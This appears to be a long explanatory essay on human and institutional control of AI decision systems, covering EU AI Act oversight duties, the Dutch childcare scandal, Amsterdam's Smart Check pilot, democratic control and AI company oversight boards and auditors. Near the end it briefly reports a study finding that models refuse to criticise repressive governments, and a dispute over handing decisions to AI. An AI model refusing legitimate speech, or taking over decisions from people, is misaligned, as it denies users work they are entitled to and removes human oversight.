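| Power | Give her a clear way to override or stop the system | Let her use it without penalty, and act on her corrections |
| Knowledge | Teach her the system's usual errors and how to read its output | Give her access to facts the software lacks, and to the later results of her decisions |
| Attention | Pick out the cases that most need a check | Set a workload that leaves time for the check |
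| Motivation | Make the work more varied and put her in touch with colleagues | Reward her for finding errors, and stop favouring biased results |

Imagining a perfectly trained reviewer with an ideal screen is one way to tell the two kinds of failure apart. If she would still fail, the organisation is the cause. The inexperienced radiologists would probably improve with practice, since the experienced ones coped better with bad advice. But even an expert marker would have only 15 seconds per answer, and even an ideal tutor's comments would have gone into the course's learning assistant only once.

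Guidance on when to override the software depends on both training and a management decision. The professionals in the European study asked for more of this guidance, and a trainer could teach it in an afternoon. But before there is anything to teach, managers have to decide whether a recruiter may reject the top-ranked candidate because the software's rankings look discriminatory.

Similarly, the professionals said they could not judge the software because they never learned how its recommendations had turned out. A screen can display these results only if the company follows up with the people it hired and, ideally, finds out something about the people it rejected.

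### Do the law's duties amount to control?

A controller needs a goal, a means of action, a model of the system and feedback about it. Suppose a company uses software to shortlist job applicants, and its recruiters go along with the software's bias against women. Suspending the software is a powerful means of action, and Article 26 requires the company to do so once it has reason to think the software presents a risk. The company also has some feedback, since it must monitor the software and keep the logs. This control by the organisation could stop the bias even if no recruiter ever overruled the software.

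But the feedback may not show the problem. The company monitors the software according to the provider's instructions, and it only has to keep the logs that the software generates automatically. Neither the monitoring nor the logs have to cover how long recruiters spend on each applicant, how often they disagree with the software, or whether the final shortlists discriminate. In the European experiment, the researchers found the discrimination by comparing the final choices of hundreds of people. A recruiter who looks at one pair of applicants at a time cannot see this pattern, and neither can a company that tests only its software.

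The monitoring duty may add little for banks, because Article 26 treats financial institutions as having met it if they follow the existing financial rules on internal governance. Banks must still assess an AI system's effect on fundamental rights, but Article 27 requires them only to describe their oversight measures, not to provide evidence that the measures work.

Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a system "effectively", so a regulator could ask for evidence of results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. The professionals in the European study would have done well on a checklist, because they worked in the relevant field, had been warned about the generic software, and were free to reject every recommendation. Their choices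 still became discriminatory when they used the software.

While the Act was still a draft, Walter (2023) argued that lawmakers should rely on human monitors only where there is proof that the monitors prevent harm in the case at hand. This standard is demanding, but organisations that cannot afford a full experiment could still insert a few recommendations they know to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch.

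The Act comes closest to outside control in its rules for police who use face recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect. They need authorisation from a judge or another authority whose decision is binding, no later than 48 hours after they start. The initial identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence is exempt. If the authority refuses, the police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to that use. This control works even if the officer using the software trusts it completely.

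Most of the other duties support the individual reviewer. They give a deployer real control over whether it keeps using a system, but require little control over how its staff use it. Article 26 expressly leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources. A regulator might interpret the "necessary support" owed to reviewers as including enough time and staff, but the article does not explicitly require either. A company could therefore write "authority to override" into a job description, set a quota that makes overriding impractical, and still have a fair chance of complying.

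*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the European study, recommends going further. Organisations would monitor the combined decisions of people and software for bias, require reviewers to justify their overrides, and show reviewers data on their own performance. Managers would then have the feedback that Article 26 does not guarantee them, but they would also have to act on it, which may be awkward if reviewers have been doing what the company wanted. Ben Green, whose work Crick cites, would put the burden on the institution before it adopts a system.

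## Institutions designed to control AI systems

Suppose a city's benefits office wants to buy software that scores each new claim for fraud risk and flags the riskiest. A caseworker would review every flagged claim before the office opened an investigation, and many laws would treat that caseworker as the main safeguard. Several recent proposals would give institutions more of the control. They can be compared by who may refuse the software, who sees its errors, who can suspend it, and how a claimant gets a hearing.

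### What the control is for

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that we can't design human control well until we have decided what it is for. She lists five purposes:

1. **Safety and precision:** people catch mistakes that the software would make.
2. **Responsibility and accountability:** somebody can answer for the outcome.
3. **Morality and dignity:** a machine should not make certain decisions, such as whom to kill, without a person.
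4. **Democratic engagement and consent:** the people subject to a system can understand it, and accept or challenge it.
5. **Institutional stability:** visible human involvement gives the public a reason to trust the institution.

The benefits office needs different arrangements for safety than for democratic engagement. For safety, the city should test the caseworkers, the software and various combinations of the two, then keep whichever makes the fewest mistakes, even if that is the software alone. If the purpose is democratic engagement, claimants must be able to find out why the software flagged them and challenge it, however accurate it is. A caseworker may only need to know when to distrust a score to keep the system safe, but a claimant needs to know the reasons for her own score.

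An office usually has several of these purposes at once, so the list alone isn't enough to choose a design. But it makes it easier to spot when an office evades a question about one purpose by answering with evidence about another, such as citing a low error rate to a claimant who asked for an explanation. Institutional stability is a problematic purpose because the appearance of control may be enough to achieve it. Davidovic leaves open whether stability is a good reason for human control. It seems a poor one for a benefits office, since claimants gain nothing from trusting a caseworker who can't catch errors.

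### Who may refuse the software

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the software produces a particular result, such as when a caseworker reviews a flagged claim.

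One of the two flaws Green finds in these policies is that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. He cites experiments on reviewers and evidence from real use. Police in London believed that face-recognition matches were right three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates.

The other flaw is that the policies make bad software look acceptable and shift the blame to junior staff. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that changes none. In Detroit, police arrested the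 wrong man after a false face match, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and his department had chosen to use it.

The evidence on human performance is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He notes that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores. But his proposal depends only on the weaker claim that a government should not assume oversight works without evidence, which is hard to dispute.

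He proposes a two-stage process to replace the caseworker as the main safeguard. In the first stage, the agency writes a report to justify the software. The agency must rule out any use that violates fundamental rights, however accurate the software is. It then considers how much discretion the decision requires and how much to trust the software, given its test results, its openness to inspection and the stakes.

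| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy software** | Mainly or only people decide, with software where research shows a benefit | Only people decide |
| **More trustworthy software** | Mainly or only software decides | Mainly or only people decide, with software where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the software, the agency must also show by experiment that the software can be overseen by people and improves their decisions. Green suggests cheap laboratory studies with laypeople, followed by studies with practitioners and monitoring after adoption.

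In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the software without approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires a department that wants surveillance technology to publish a report, discuss it at an open council meeting and get the council's approval. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and must consider the public's comments.

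The benefits office makes two decisions that belong in different columns of the table. Choosing which claims to check needs fairly little discretion, so trustworthy software might do it, but deciding whether a parent who forgot a signature meant to cheat needs a lot of discretion.

The city council could also refuse software that performed well in tests. Suppose 3% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the software flags 80% of the fraudulent claims and 10% of the honest ones. It would flag 240 fraudulent claims and 970 honest ones, so about four out of five people flagged would have done nothing wrong. The vendor can supply these figures, but someone with a mandate from the city's residents has to decide whether they are acceptable.

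### Who sees its errors

Like the recruiters in the European experiment, a caseworker who sees one case at a time cannot see the overall pattern of errors. She would also never see the 60 fraudulent claims that the software missed. To find those, the office would have to investigate a random sample of unflagged claims and have someone compare the results.

The legal scholar Johann Laux separates these jobs. First-degree overseers, such as the caseworker, help to make the decision. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, check it afterwards and can have it corrected. Both may lack the necessary skill or have bad incentives, so Laux would build distrust of them into the institution. He takes the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who held that democracies earn trust by institutionalising distrust, for instance through regular elections and independent courts. Laux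 derives six principles from it, which at the benefits office would work roughly like this:

- **Justification:** the office shows with evidence that its overseers can do their job.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so that none of them goes easy on the office to win the next contract.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, which makes it harder for one person's bias or self-interest to settle the matter.
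- **Limited competence of institutions:** overseers check one another, and none of them can take over the others' powers.
- **Justiciability and accountability:** claimants can appeal, and can take the office to court.
- **Transparency:** the office publishes how its oversight works and how well it performs.

These principles can conflict. For example, rotating auditors protects their independence but limits their inside knowledge, a tension Thompson also found in his overseers. Laux accepts that each institution will have to balance the principles for itself.

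In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) worries more about isolation than about self-interest. She argues that the quality of oversight depends on relationships among the professionals who use a system, between them and its developers, and between them and the people their decisions affect. She relies on research that found that expertise in fields such as radiology, policing and law develops through interaction. For example, a caseworker who would once have asked a colleague about an odd claim may now accept a precise-looking score. If the two had talked, they might have realised that the software keeps flagging people who move house a lot, though they would also need to know a developer who could do something about it.

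This is plausible, but the research concerns how expertise develops and does not show that closer relationships reduce wrongful decisions. Banks's proposal is also in tension with Laux's, because a caseworker who works closely with the developers may become reluctant to report that the software is failing. To address this, the office could encourage that contact but give the audit to someone who depends on neither group and reports to the council.

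### Who can suspend it

Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, centres his account of control on who can stop an AI system. If an auditor finds that software discriminates, for example, somebody must still be able to switch it off. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026), meaningful control requires a responsible person or body that receives the relevant information, has authority over the function and has the practical means to intervene. That person or body must also keep these powers as systems and vendors change.

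Sidney's Institutional Authority Test has six parts: authority, intervention authority, accountability, runtime governance, coordination and public legitimacy. It is an untested proposal, and an agency that wanted to use it would have to turn each part into something it could check. The benefits office might ask:

- whether a named official has the legal power to decide how it uses the software
- whether she can actually suspend it tonight
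- to whom she answers
- who watches the software while it runs
- whether the office, the vendor and the regulator know which of them acts on a warning
- whether the public has accepted the arrangement

An office could easily have legal authority over an AI system without knowing how to control it. For example, the head of benefits may have full legal authority over the software, while only the vendor knows how to turn off the scoring without also stopping everyone's payments.

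Sidney uses the term "authority drift" for the gradual transfer of practical decision power to AI systems or outside providers without an explicit decision to give up control. At the benefits office, caseworkers might read every claim in the first year but only the flagged ones in the second. In the third year, a routine vendor update might change the flagging threshold after the only employee who would have noticed has retired. Rasmussen described a similar drift towards danger in industry, but here the office is losing the power to decide as well as its safety margin. The office would miss this drift if it checked only at the time of purchase, so it would have to check again after each major update and each new contract.

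In an interview with Imminent, a research site run by a translation company, Sidney argues that the terms of a procurement contract settle who has authority over an AI system. A city that buys the software without the right to audit or pause it has given up much of its control before the first claim arrives. In the FedScoop article *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, he says that before agencies start using a system, they should set up audit trails and escalation procedures and name officials who can override or suspend it.

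### How a claimant is heard

Green objects that the right to human review in data protection law puts the burden on people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to exercise it. A family that wins its appeal after six months may already have lost its home.

The benefits office could instead tell a claimant straight away that the software flagged her claim, give her the reasons, and hear her reply before stopping any payment. Giving reasons serves Davidovic's democratic purpose, and talking to claimants directly builds one of the relationships that Banks considers necessary. If the office still decides against the claimant, Laux's principles would let her appeal to a body outside the fraud team.

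Appeals can also reveal errors in the software. If claimants win 30 of their first 100 appeals, the official who can suspend the software should receive that figure and the reasons they won. Appeals are a biased sample, though, because the people least able to defend themselves are probably also the least likely to appeal.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In 2013 the Dutch tax authority adopted a self-learning model that scored childcare benefit applications for the risk of errors and fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model gave higher risk scores to people without Dutch nationality. Officials reviewed the high-risk applications by hand but could not see what had raised the scores. The authority was also under pressure to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to pay for its anti-fraud work. This gave officials an incentive to seize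 funds whether or not the accusations were right.

The authority could reclaim all the benefits a family had received over a single missing signature. If a parent had been labelled a fraudster and owed more than €3,000, officials assumed without checking that she had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and she lost the right to repay in instalments. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of people, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

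As in the officers' account of Lavender, a human was already in the loop, so each of the proposed institutions would have had to catch a problem other than the lack of human involvement.

Under Green's process, the authority would have had to defend its use of nationality in a public report and show that officials could check scores they could not explain. Both would have been difficult, but parliament might have approved the model anyway, because fraud had been a prominent political theme for decades and governments had repeatedly tightened enforcement.

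Laux's distrust of incentives applies most directly to the pressure to recover money. An independent auditor could have pointed out that the authority benefited from its own accusations. Banks's approach would have required officials to communicate with parents and with the people who understood the model. Asking Davidovic's question about purpose would have shown that the manual review helped the authority find fraud, while nothing comparable helped parents contest an accusation.

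Sidney's test would have had to detect that nobody could act on a warning. In 2016 and 2017, four advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble, but those in charge took years to acknowledge the scale of the problem. Amnesty International blames the failure of oversight on its fragmentation, the authority's secrecy and the absence of binding human rights supervision.

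None of these designs would have been enough if it had covered only the software. A perfectly accurate model would still have flagged parents with a missing signature to an office that could demand all the money back. An institution that controls a benefits system therefore has to review what happens to people after the software flags them, including the penalties.

### How Amsterdam stopped its own system

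Amsterdam later built Smart Check, software much like the system in our example, and the city's records show which safeguards worked. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by three news organisations, describes the project. Smart Check used 15 characteristics to decide which welfare applications should be investigated. It left out nationality, gender and age.

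The first version was still nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The developers reweighted the training data, and the model then wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. It also seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

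The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that represents benefit recipients, objected to the city's plan to score applications for fraud. The city dropped some variables in response, but in March 2022 the committee asked it to abandon the project, arguing that scoring everybody was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The committee could only advise, and the city went ahead. The elected city council heard about the pilot in the month it was due to start, and one councillor complained that the city was informing the council instead of asking it.

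In the 2023 pilot, the software scored nearly 1,600 real applications while caseworkers assessed the same ones. It flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at identifying applications that needed a closer look. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The project team wanted about another year to improve the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot.

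This case is good evidence that an institution can stop a system before it does widespread harm, but only some of the safeguards helped. The expert approvals did not predict the failure. A council vote before the pilot might not have prevented it either, because the figures looked good at that point, which is a problem for any process that puts most of its effort into approval before use. A comparison with caseworkers on live applications exposed the fault, and an official with the power to stop the project ended it. He later told the council that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing, so accountability in Bovens's sense worked in advance.

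The decision also returned applicants to the old process, which the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but has postponed it several times.

### Registers, audits and courts

The Netherlands has a public register of government algorithms, the Algorithm Register, and Amsterdam added Smart Check to it before the pilot. The entry, *Researchworthiness*, lists the data the system used, the assessments the city carried out and the employees who made each decision. A claimant or journalist could learn from the entry that the system existed and what to ask about.

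But the entry is now outdated and misleading. The city marked the system "out of use", and the entry was last changed in September 2025, yet it still states that the model assesses applications better than staff do and treats most groups more equally. It does not mention that the pilot found otherwise. Another city consulting the register could conclude that Smart Check had succeeded.

Amsterdam gave the journalists several versions of the model, along with data on its performance. They confirmed the city's findings and discovered that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, which the city had not tested. An outside audit can therefore find problems that an agency missed, even when the agency has examined its own system carefully, provided that the auditor gets the data.

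Courts can suspend systems too. In 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a Dutch government system that scored people's risk of committing welfare and tax fraud, was unlawful because it did not adequately protect privacy. Sidney told Imminent that this was the clearest recent example of an institution stopping such a system, with very few others. Rotterdam also suspended a welfare-fraud system, which journalists found to be biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch.

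These cases show that registers, audits and courts can work, but not how often they do. A harmful system that passes every review does not become a known case until somebody uncovers the harm. The cases also all come from one country, where a national scandal had made officials, judges and reporters unusually alert.

### Cost, capture, paperwork and judgement

Institutional control is expensive and slow. Smart Check took years and cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city had expected the system to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, so by its estimates each year of review delayed those benefits. But the savings depended on the software outperforming caseworkers, and it did not. Mistakes can cost far more than reviews. By June 2021 the Dutch government had paid at least €30,000 each to 19,000 victims of the childcare scandal, a total of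 at least €570 million, although the risk model was only one cause of that scandal. Green would limit his process to high-stakes uses, which seems sensible because low-stakes software such as a spam filter does not need a public hearing.

Capture is harder to prevent. The agency that wants the software also writes the report that justifies it, and it may depend on the vendor for the facts. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, researchers asked NNIT, a company involved in Denmark's welfare-fraud algorithms, about its contracts. NNIT cited confidentiality and did not disclose any human rights checks it had made. Rotating auditors would not solve this if none of them could see the system, so the city has to secure access in the contract while the vendor still wants the sale. Elected bodies can also fail to protect claimants when being tough on fraud wins votes.

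Reviews can also turn into paperwork. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to Amsterdam, complained that the city had used every recommended tool and still continued with a fundamentally bad idea. A form about bias does not require anyone to ask whether the city should score its residents at all. One partial remedy is to decide before a trial which results would end it. Amsterdam had committed to judging Smart Check on bias and performance, which made the poor results hard to dismiss.

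The last objection is that institutions judge software by its average results and may overlook the individual claimant. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that individual judgement is the problem, because people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and so ignore a system's advice when they would benefit most from following it. He concludes that decision makers should bind themselves in advance to deferring to the AI.

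His argument is strongest when the software has proved better than people at a task that is only prediction. Smart Check didn't meet that condition, because it did no better than the caseworkers. Even with better software, the benefits office could follow its recommendations about which claims to check and still let an official who has heard the claimant decide whether there was fraud. In the childcare scandal, an official who was free to overlook a missing signature could have spared a family years of debt.

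## Whose control counts as legitimate

City officials were firmly in control of Smart Check when they overruled the committee that represents Amsterdam's benefit recipients. Showing that people control a system doesn't establish that the right people control it.

### Control by whom, and over what

The philosopher Scott Robbins examines the phrase "meaningful human control" word by word. He thinks designers and companies too often settle on one meaning and overlook the others, and he doesn't try to identify a single true one himself.

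"Meaningful" may describe the human, since only some people are fit to control a given system. Someone without medical training can't check software that reads X-rays. The word may also describe the control, which requires a basis for overruling the system. Robbins mentions Eyal Weizman, who lost permission to travel to the United States because an algorithm had flagged him as a security threat. The analyst on the case did not know why, so had no basis for overruling it. Or "meaningful" may describe decisions about what matters in life, such as what counts as good art or a good job candidate, which Robbins wants people to make. A program that applies a bank's lending rules leaves such decisions with the bank. If the program works out its own rules from past loans, and nobody can read them, people have lost some control over what makes a good borrower, even if a clerk can still reject an application.

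"Human control" can mean control over the training data, the inputs, the outputs or the settings in which people allow AI at all, and "human" can refer to several parties with different needs.

| | Needs control over | Loses it when |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer** | Whether to build the system, and from what data | Nobody checks where the data came from or who labelled them |
| **Operator** | What the system does in the case at hand | She cannot check its output or override it |
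| **Affected person** | How she acts around the system and protects her interests | She cannot tell whether it has noticed her or what it responds to |
| **Government** | Where people may use AI, and for what | The system is so opaque that officials leave the judgement to the company |

One party's control over an AI system does not make up for another party's lack of it. Robbins, for example, makes eye contact with drivers when he cycles, to make sure they have seen him. Eye contact with a passenger in a self-driving car would not tell him whether the car had detected him, however good the passenger's override button is.

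### A system that obeys its owner

Suppose a landlord owns most of the rented homes in a small town and uses software to set the rents. He wants as much rent as the law allows. The software finds the tenants who cannot easily move, because they are ill or have children at the local school, and charges them the most. It does what he wants every time. He understands how it works and can switch it off with one click.

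When a landlord fully controls the software that sets rents, his tenants still have no control over it, because they don't know what raises their rent and can't do anything about it. Making the software more obedient to him would only make them worse off.

The landlord's control would be a problem even if he weren't greedy. Suppose he had the software charge ill tenants less. They would be better off, but he could reverse the change without asking anyone. So good results don't establish who has the right to decide, and software that obeys its operator may still produce bad ones.

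### Democratic control, weak and strong

In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, a paper for the 2024 FAccT conference on fairness and accountability in computing, Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that people in the tenants' position should share in the decision. His principle is that those who take part in an activity, use it or feel its effects ought to control it. He says standards bodies and expert groups now settle many questions of value about AI by their own methods, and most people have no say.

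He thinks that holding individuals accountable is necessary but not enough. It comes too late for people a system has already harmed, and some harms do not come from any single decision. Officials in Kentucky withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud, but the social work it had automated stayed automated, and the social workers did not regain their old skills.

The weaker form of democratic control covers only what governments do with AI. Citizens must know which systems their government uses and what for. Where the impact is serious, an authority outside the executive must supervise the use, and a specific law must authorise it, so an agency can't buy a risk model the way it buys a word processor. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts secrecy about some details but rejects secret systems, partly because foreign states are often more likely to find out about them than the country's own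 citizens are.

He bases the supervising authority on an idea from the Chinese revolutionary leader Sun Yat-sen. Sun wanted a separate "control" branch of government with the power to audit, censure and impeach officials and to order corrections. He did not trust a legislature with this power, because legislators might overuse it against a president from another party and never use it against one of their own. Taiwan adopted a version of the idea, the Control Yuan. A similar body for AI could halt a system, restrict it or have it changed, which the advisory bodies that warned about Dutch childcare benefits had no power to do. A country that does not want to rewrite its constitution could instead set up an agency with a board that the legislature appoints and nobody can dismiss without good cause.

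The stronger form also covers private systems, and it gives power to the people a system affects as well as to the electorate. It includes the decision whether to use AI at all in a field such as child protection. The public would mainly decide which uses to permit, and sometimes how a particular workplace may use a system, but it would not choose accuracy metrics or run the machines. For example, Amazon tracks its warehouse workers closely. A national rule could limit such tracking, and workers' representatives in each warehouse could supervise the details, perhaps by having the company track items instead of people.

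Bogiatzis-Gibbons proposes several connected institutions for this. A national citizens' assembly would set the purposes and values that AI should serve, and a successor would meet periodically to consider whether new technology calls for another debate. Separate bodies would make rules for important sectors. The aged-care body might include representatives of older people, staff, care-home owners and carers at home. International forums would deal with conflicts between countries, although their decisions probably couldn't bind those countries. In the landlord's case, the national assembly might forbid software to use tenants' health in setting rents, and a housing body that included tenants would work out the remaining rules.

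These decisions would be binding, because participation without power has little chance of achieving justice. Amsterdam's committee could only advise, so it would not meet this standard. But Bogiatzis-Gibbons largely leaves open how the bodies would choose their members and vote. This is a big gap in a theory of legitimacy, because a housing body with nine landlords and one tenant could also make binding decisions.

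### The case against democratising AI

Johannes Himmelreich argued against "democratising AI" in 2023. According to Bogiatzis-Gibbons, he objected that democratic decisions require a lot of resources. He also argued that new bodies may take authority away from courts, parliaments and civil services that already have it, and may know too little to exercise meaningful control. Himmelreich would prefer to make existing administrative and executive bodies more democratic.

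Himmelreich and Bogiatzis-Gibbons disagree mainly about the citizens' assemblies. Himmelreich's alternative comes close to the weaker form, because an independent agency that can halt a government's risk model is itself an improvement in administration. Bogiatzis-Gibbons concedes the point about cost and wants few assemblies, since governments and companies run thousands of algorithms, most of them unimportant. Cost also affects who takes part, because a tenant with two jobs can't give up her weekends to discuss rent software unless someone pays her.

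On expertise, Bogiatzis-Gibbons replies that citizens can judge purposes and values after questioning rival experts. The experts have to be rivals because a single group of advisers could steer the result. This answer works well for child protection, where much of the dispute is about how far the state should intrude on families. It is less convincing when nearly everyone shares the goal and the facts are the hard part. An assembly would agree at once that a model should not help anyone build a biological weapon, but it would have to take the experts' word on whether the safeguards work.

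Speed is another difficulty. American regulators can take years to write a detailed safety rule, while AI companies may release several models in a year. An assembly that sets purposes does not have to review every release, and Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that control must sometimes come after the fact. But irreversible harms require someone to act at once under existing rules, as a health inspector can close a restaurant immediately under a law that parliament passed years ago. Assemblies would therefore need an agency beneath them to take such action.

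The public can have a say in how the landlord's software is used even though the landlord owns it. The simpler reason is that ownership has never included a right to use a thing however one likes. Car owners, for example, still have to obey the speed limit. Bogiatzis-Gibbons gives defenders of property rights another reason, which is that AI systems often rely on open-source code, public subsidies and other people's data.

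The objection from minority rights is harder to answer, because a majority may want a system that harms other people. Bogiatzis-Gibbons writes that if both main parties favour unlawful surveillance of a minority, elections can be technically free and still give people no real choice. He proposes that the sector bodies weigh how badly a decision affects a group as well as how big the group is. But he does not expect states to give non-citizens a vote, and in the childcare scandal people without Dutch nationality received higher risk scores. Non-citizens need rights that a court will enforce against the majority, as a court in The Hague did when it ruled against SyRI.

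### Companies whose rules bind all their users

A company with a popular AI model makes rules for far more people than a landlord does. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, objects that a few private firms are in effect writing a new constitution without input from citizens. The comparison has some force, because a company can change what its model will discuss for every user at once. Constantin (2026), in *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*, reports that a study by Meta's Oversight Board found leading models disproportionately likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments. These refusals may not come from a deliberate rule, but if they do, the people who live under those governments had no part in making it.

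Anthropic has published an 80-page "constitution" for its model Claude. In *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight*, Suzanne Nossel, a member of the Oversight Board, calls it "heartening, earnest and deeply alarming". She complains that the document is about "vibes, not rights". For instance, it expresses the hope that Claude will be caring and wise, which is of little use to a user whom the model treats badly.

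**Internal bodies** are the easiest check to set up. A proposal in Lawfare would have companies create in-house courts to interpret the rules for their models. The judges would be full-time employees who investigate cases themselves. Such courts could make decisions more consistent, but the judges would apply rules that their employer wrote and could rewrite. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee whose decisions are not public. According to an article in Just Security, the committee did not prevent the company from adding mental health features to its chatbot, despite calls for caution from former employees and others. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee objected and lost or never objected, so they can't hold it to account.

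Meta's Oversight Board is the best-known attempt at more independent oversight. Its 20 members make binding decisions on individual pieces of content and give policy advice that Meta must respond to (Oversight Board, 2026). In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Nossel (2026) draws on her time at the Board to assess what effective oversight of AI would require. The title alludes to Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This method works only if the sailors refuse to untie him when he changes his mind, and Meta has bound itself this way only on individual posts, not on policy.

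Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026) reports that the company had responded to 326 of the board's recommendations by December 2025. A response can be a refusal, so this number alone does not show how much influence the board has. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law journal article, argues that the board has gained a good deal of legitimacy even though it has offered no meaningful way to measure its impact and has avoided the hardest questions. Bogiatzis-Gibbons has a related worry that if such a body is called a "supreme court" when the public hardly participates in it, people may believe that democratic control already exists and stop asking for it.

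*Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Klonick and Yoshino, 2026) discusses a proposal from two of the board's members for AI companies to have independent, representative overseers who apply standards from outside the company. The companies would also need to give such a board binding authority over the model's rules, the kind of authority Meta kept for itself. A ruling on one post settles what happens to that post, but a ruling on one chatbot answer settles very little, because the conversation is over and the next user will ask something slightly different.

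**Outside auditors** can see things that the public can't. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines their task as verifying developers' safety and security claims through deep, secure access to non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from an audit of limited duration to continuous checking that would hold up even against deception. Even the best current assessments, it says, lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of confidential information. Methods are a problem too, since AI systems are changing faster than the ways of testing them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

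Under one popular plan, the government would license private organisations that compete to certify AI developers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that letting developers choose their own auditor creates a conflict of interest. It proposes requiring them to buy liability insurance instead, so that an insurer who misjudges the risk loses its own money. This could work for harms that people can sue over, but insurers would have no financial reason to prevent harms that lead to no claims, such as a model refusing to criticise a dictator.

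Auditors may also depend on the industry less directly. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. It finds that many of these organisations share staff and board members and have close ties to the industry and to charities linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that funds much work on AI risk. Evaluators who share funders and former employers may miss the same problems, although these ties do not show that any evaluation was wrong.

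The heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026. The signatories called their commitment "morally binding". Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, criticises the accord for leaving audits to the companies' own boards and naming no public authority to receive reports or impose sanctions. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, which is a fair question, though she has a stake in the answer because she runs a firm that sells AI assessments. On 3 December the White House said that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported. That deadline does not supply the sanctions Görgen found missing. In Illinois, by contrast, a state law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from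 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

**Public regulators** could go further and stop a release against the company's will. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes plans for such bodies that several company heads published in the summer of 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic based his on the American aviation regulator. Outside testers would examine every model above a certain size for four kinds of risk, and the authorities could block releases and fine companies a share of their revenue. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded body modelled on FINRA, through which American brokers police themselves under federal supervision. The article objects that the United States is building its governance of AI from such corporate blueprints and from executive power, with "no treaty, no charter, and no vote".

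A regulator can also become a political weapon. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control. Sun Yat-sen's worry about who holds the power of control applies here, as does the remedy of a board that the legislature appoints and the president can't dismiss at will.

The regulator needs the auditor to find a model's faults, and the auditor needs the regulator because only the regulator can withdraw the model. It would help if the regulator chose the auditor and charged the company for the work. Robbins warns of what can happen otherwise with the example of the Boeing 737 Max, where American authorities let Boeing do much of the certification itself and hundreds of people died in crashes.

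### The November 2026 dispute

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November 2026, describes a clash over whether people should willingly step aside for AI. According to the article, some people inside Anthropic believe that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions from humans. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) summarizes the opposing view of Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who warned against a "handover" of society and a loss of "agency and control".

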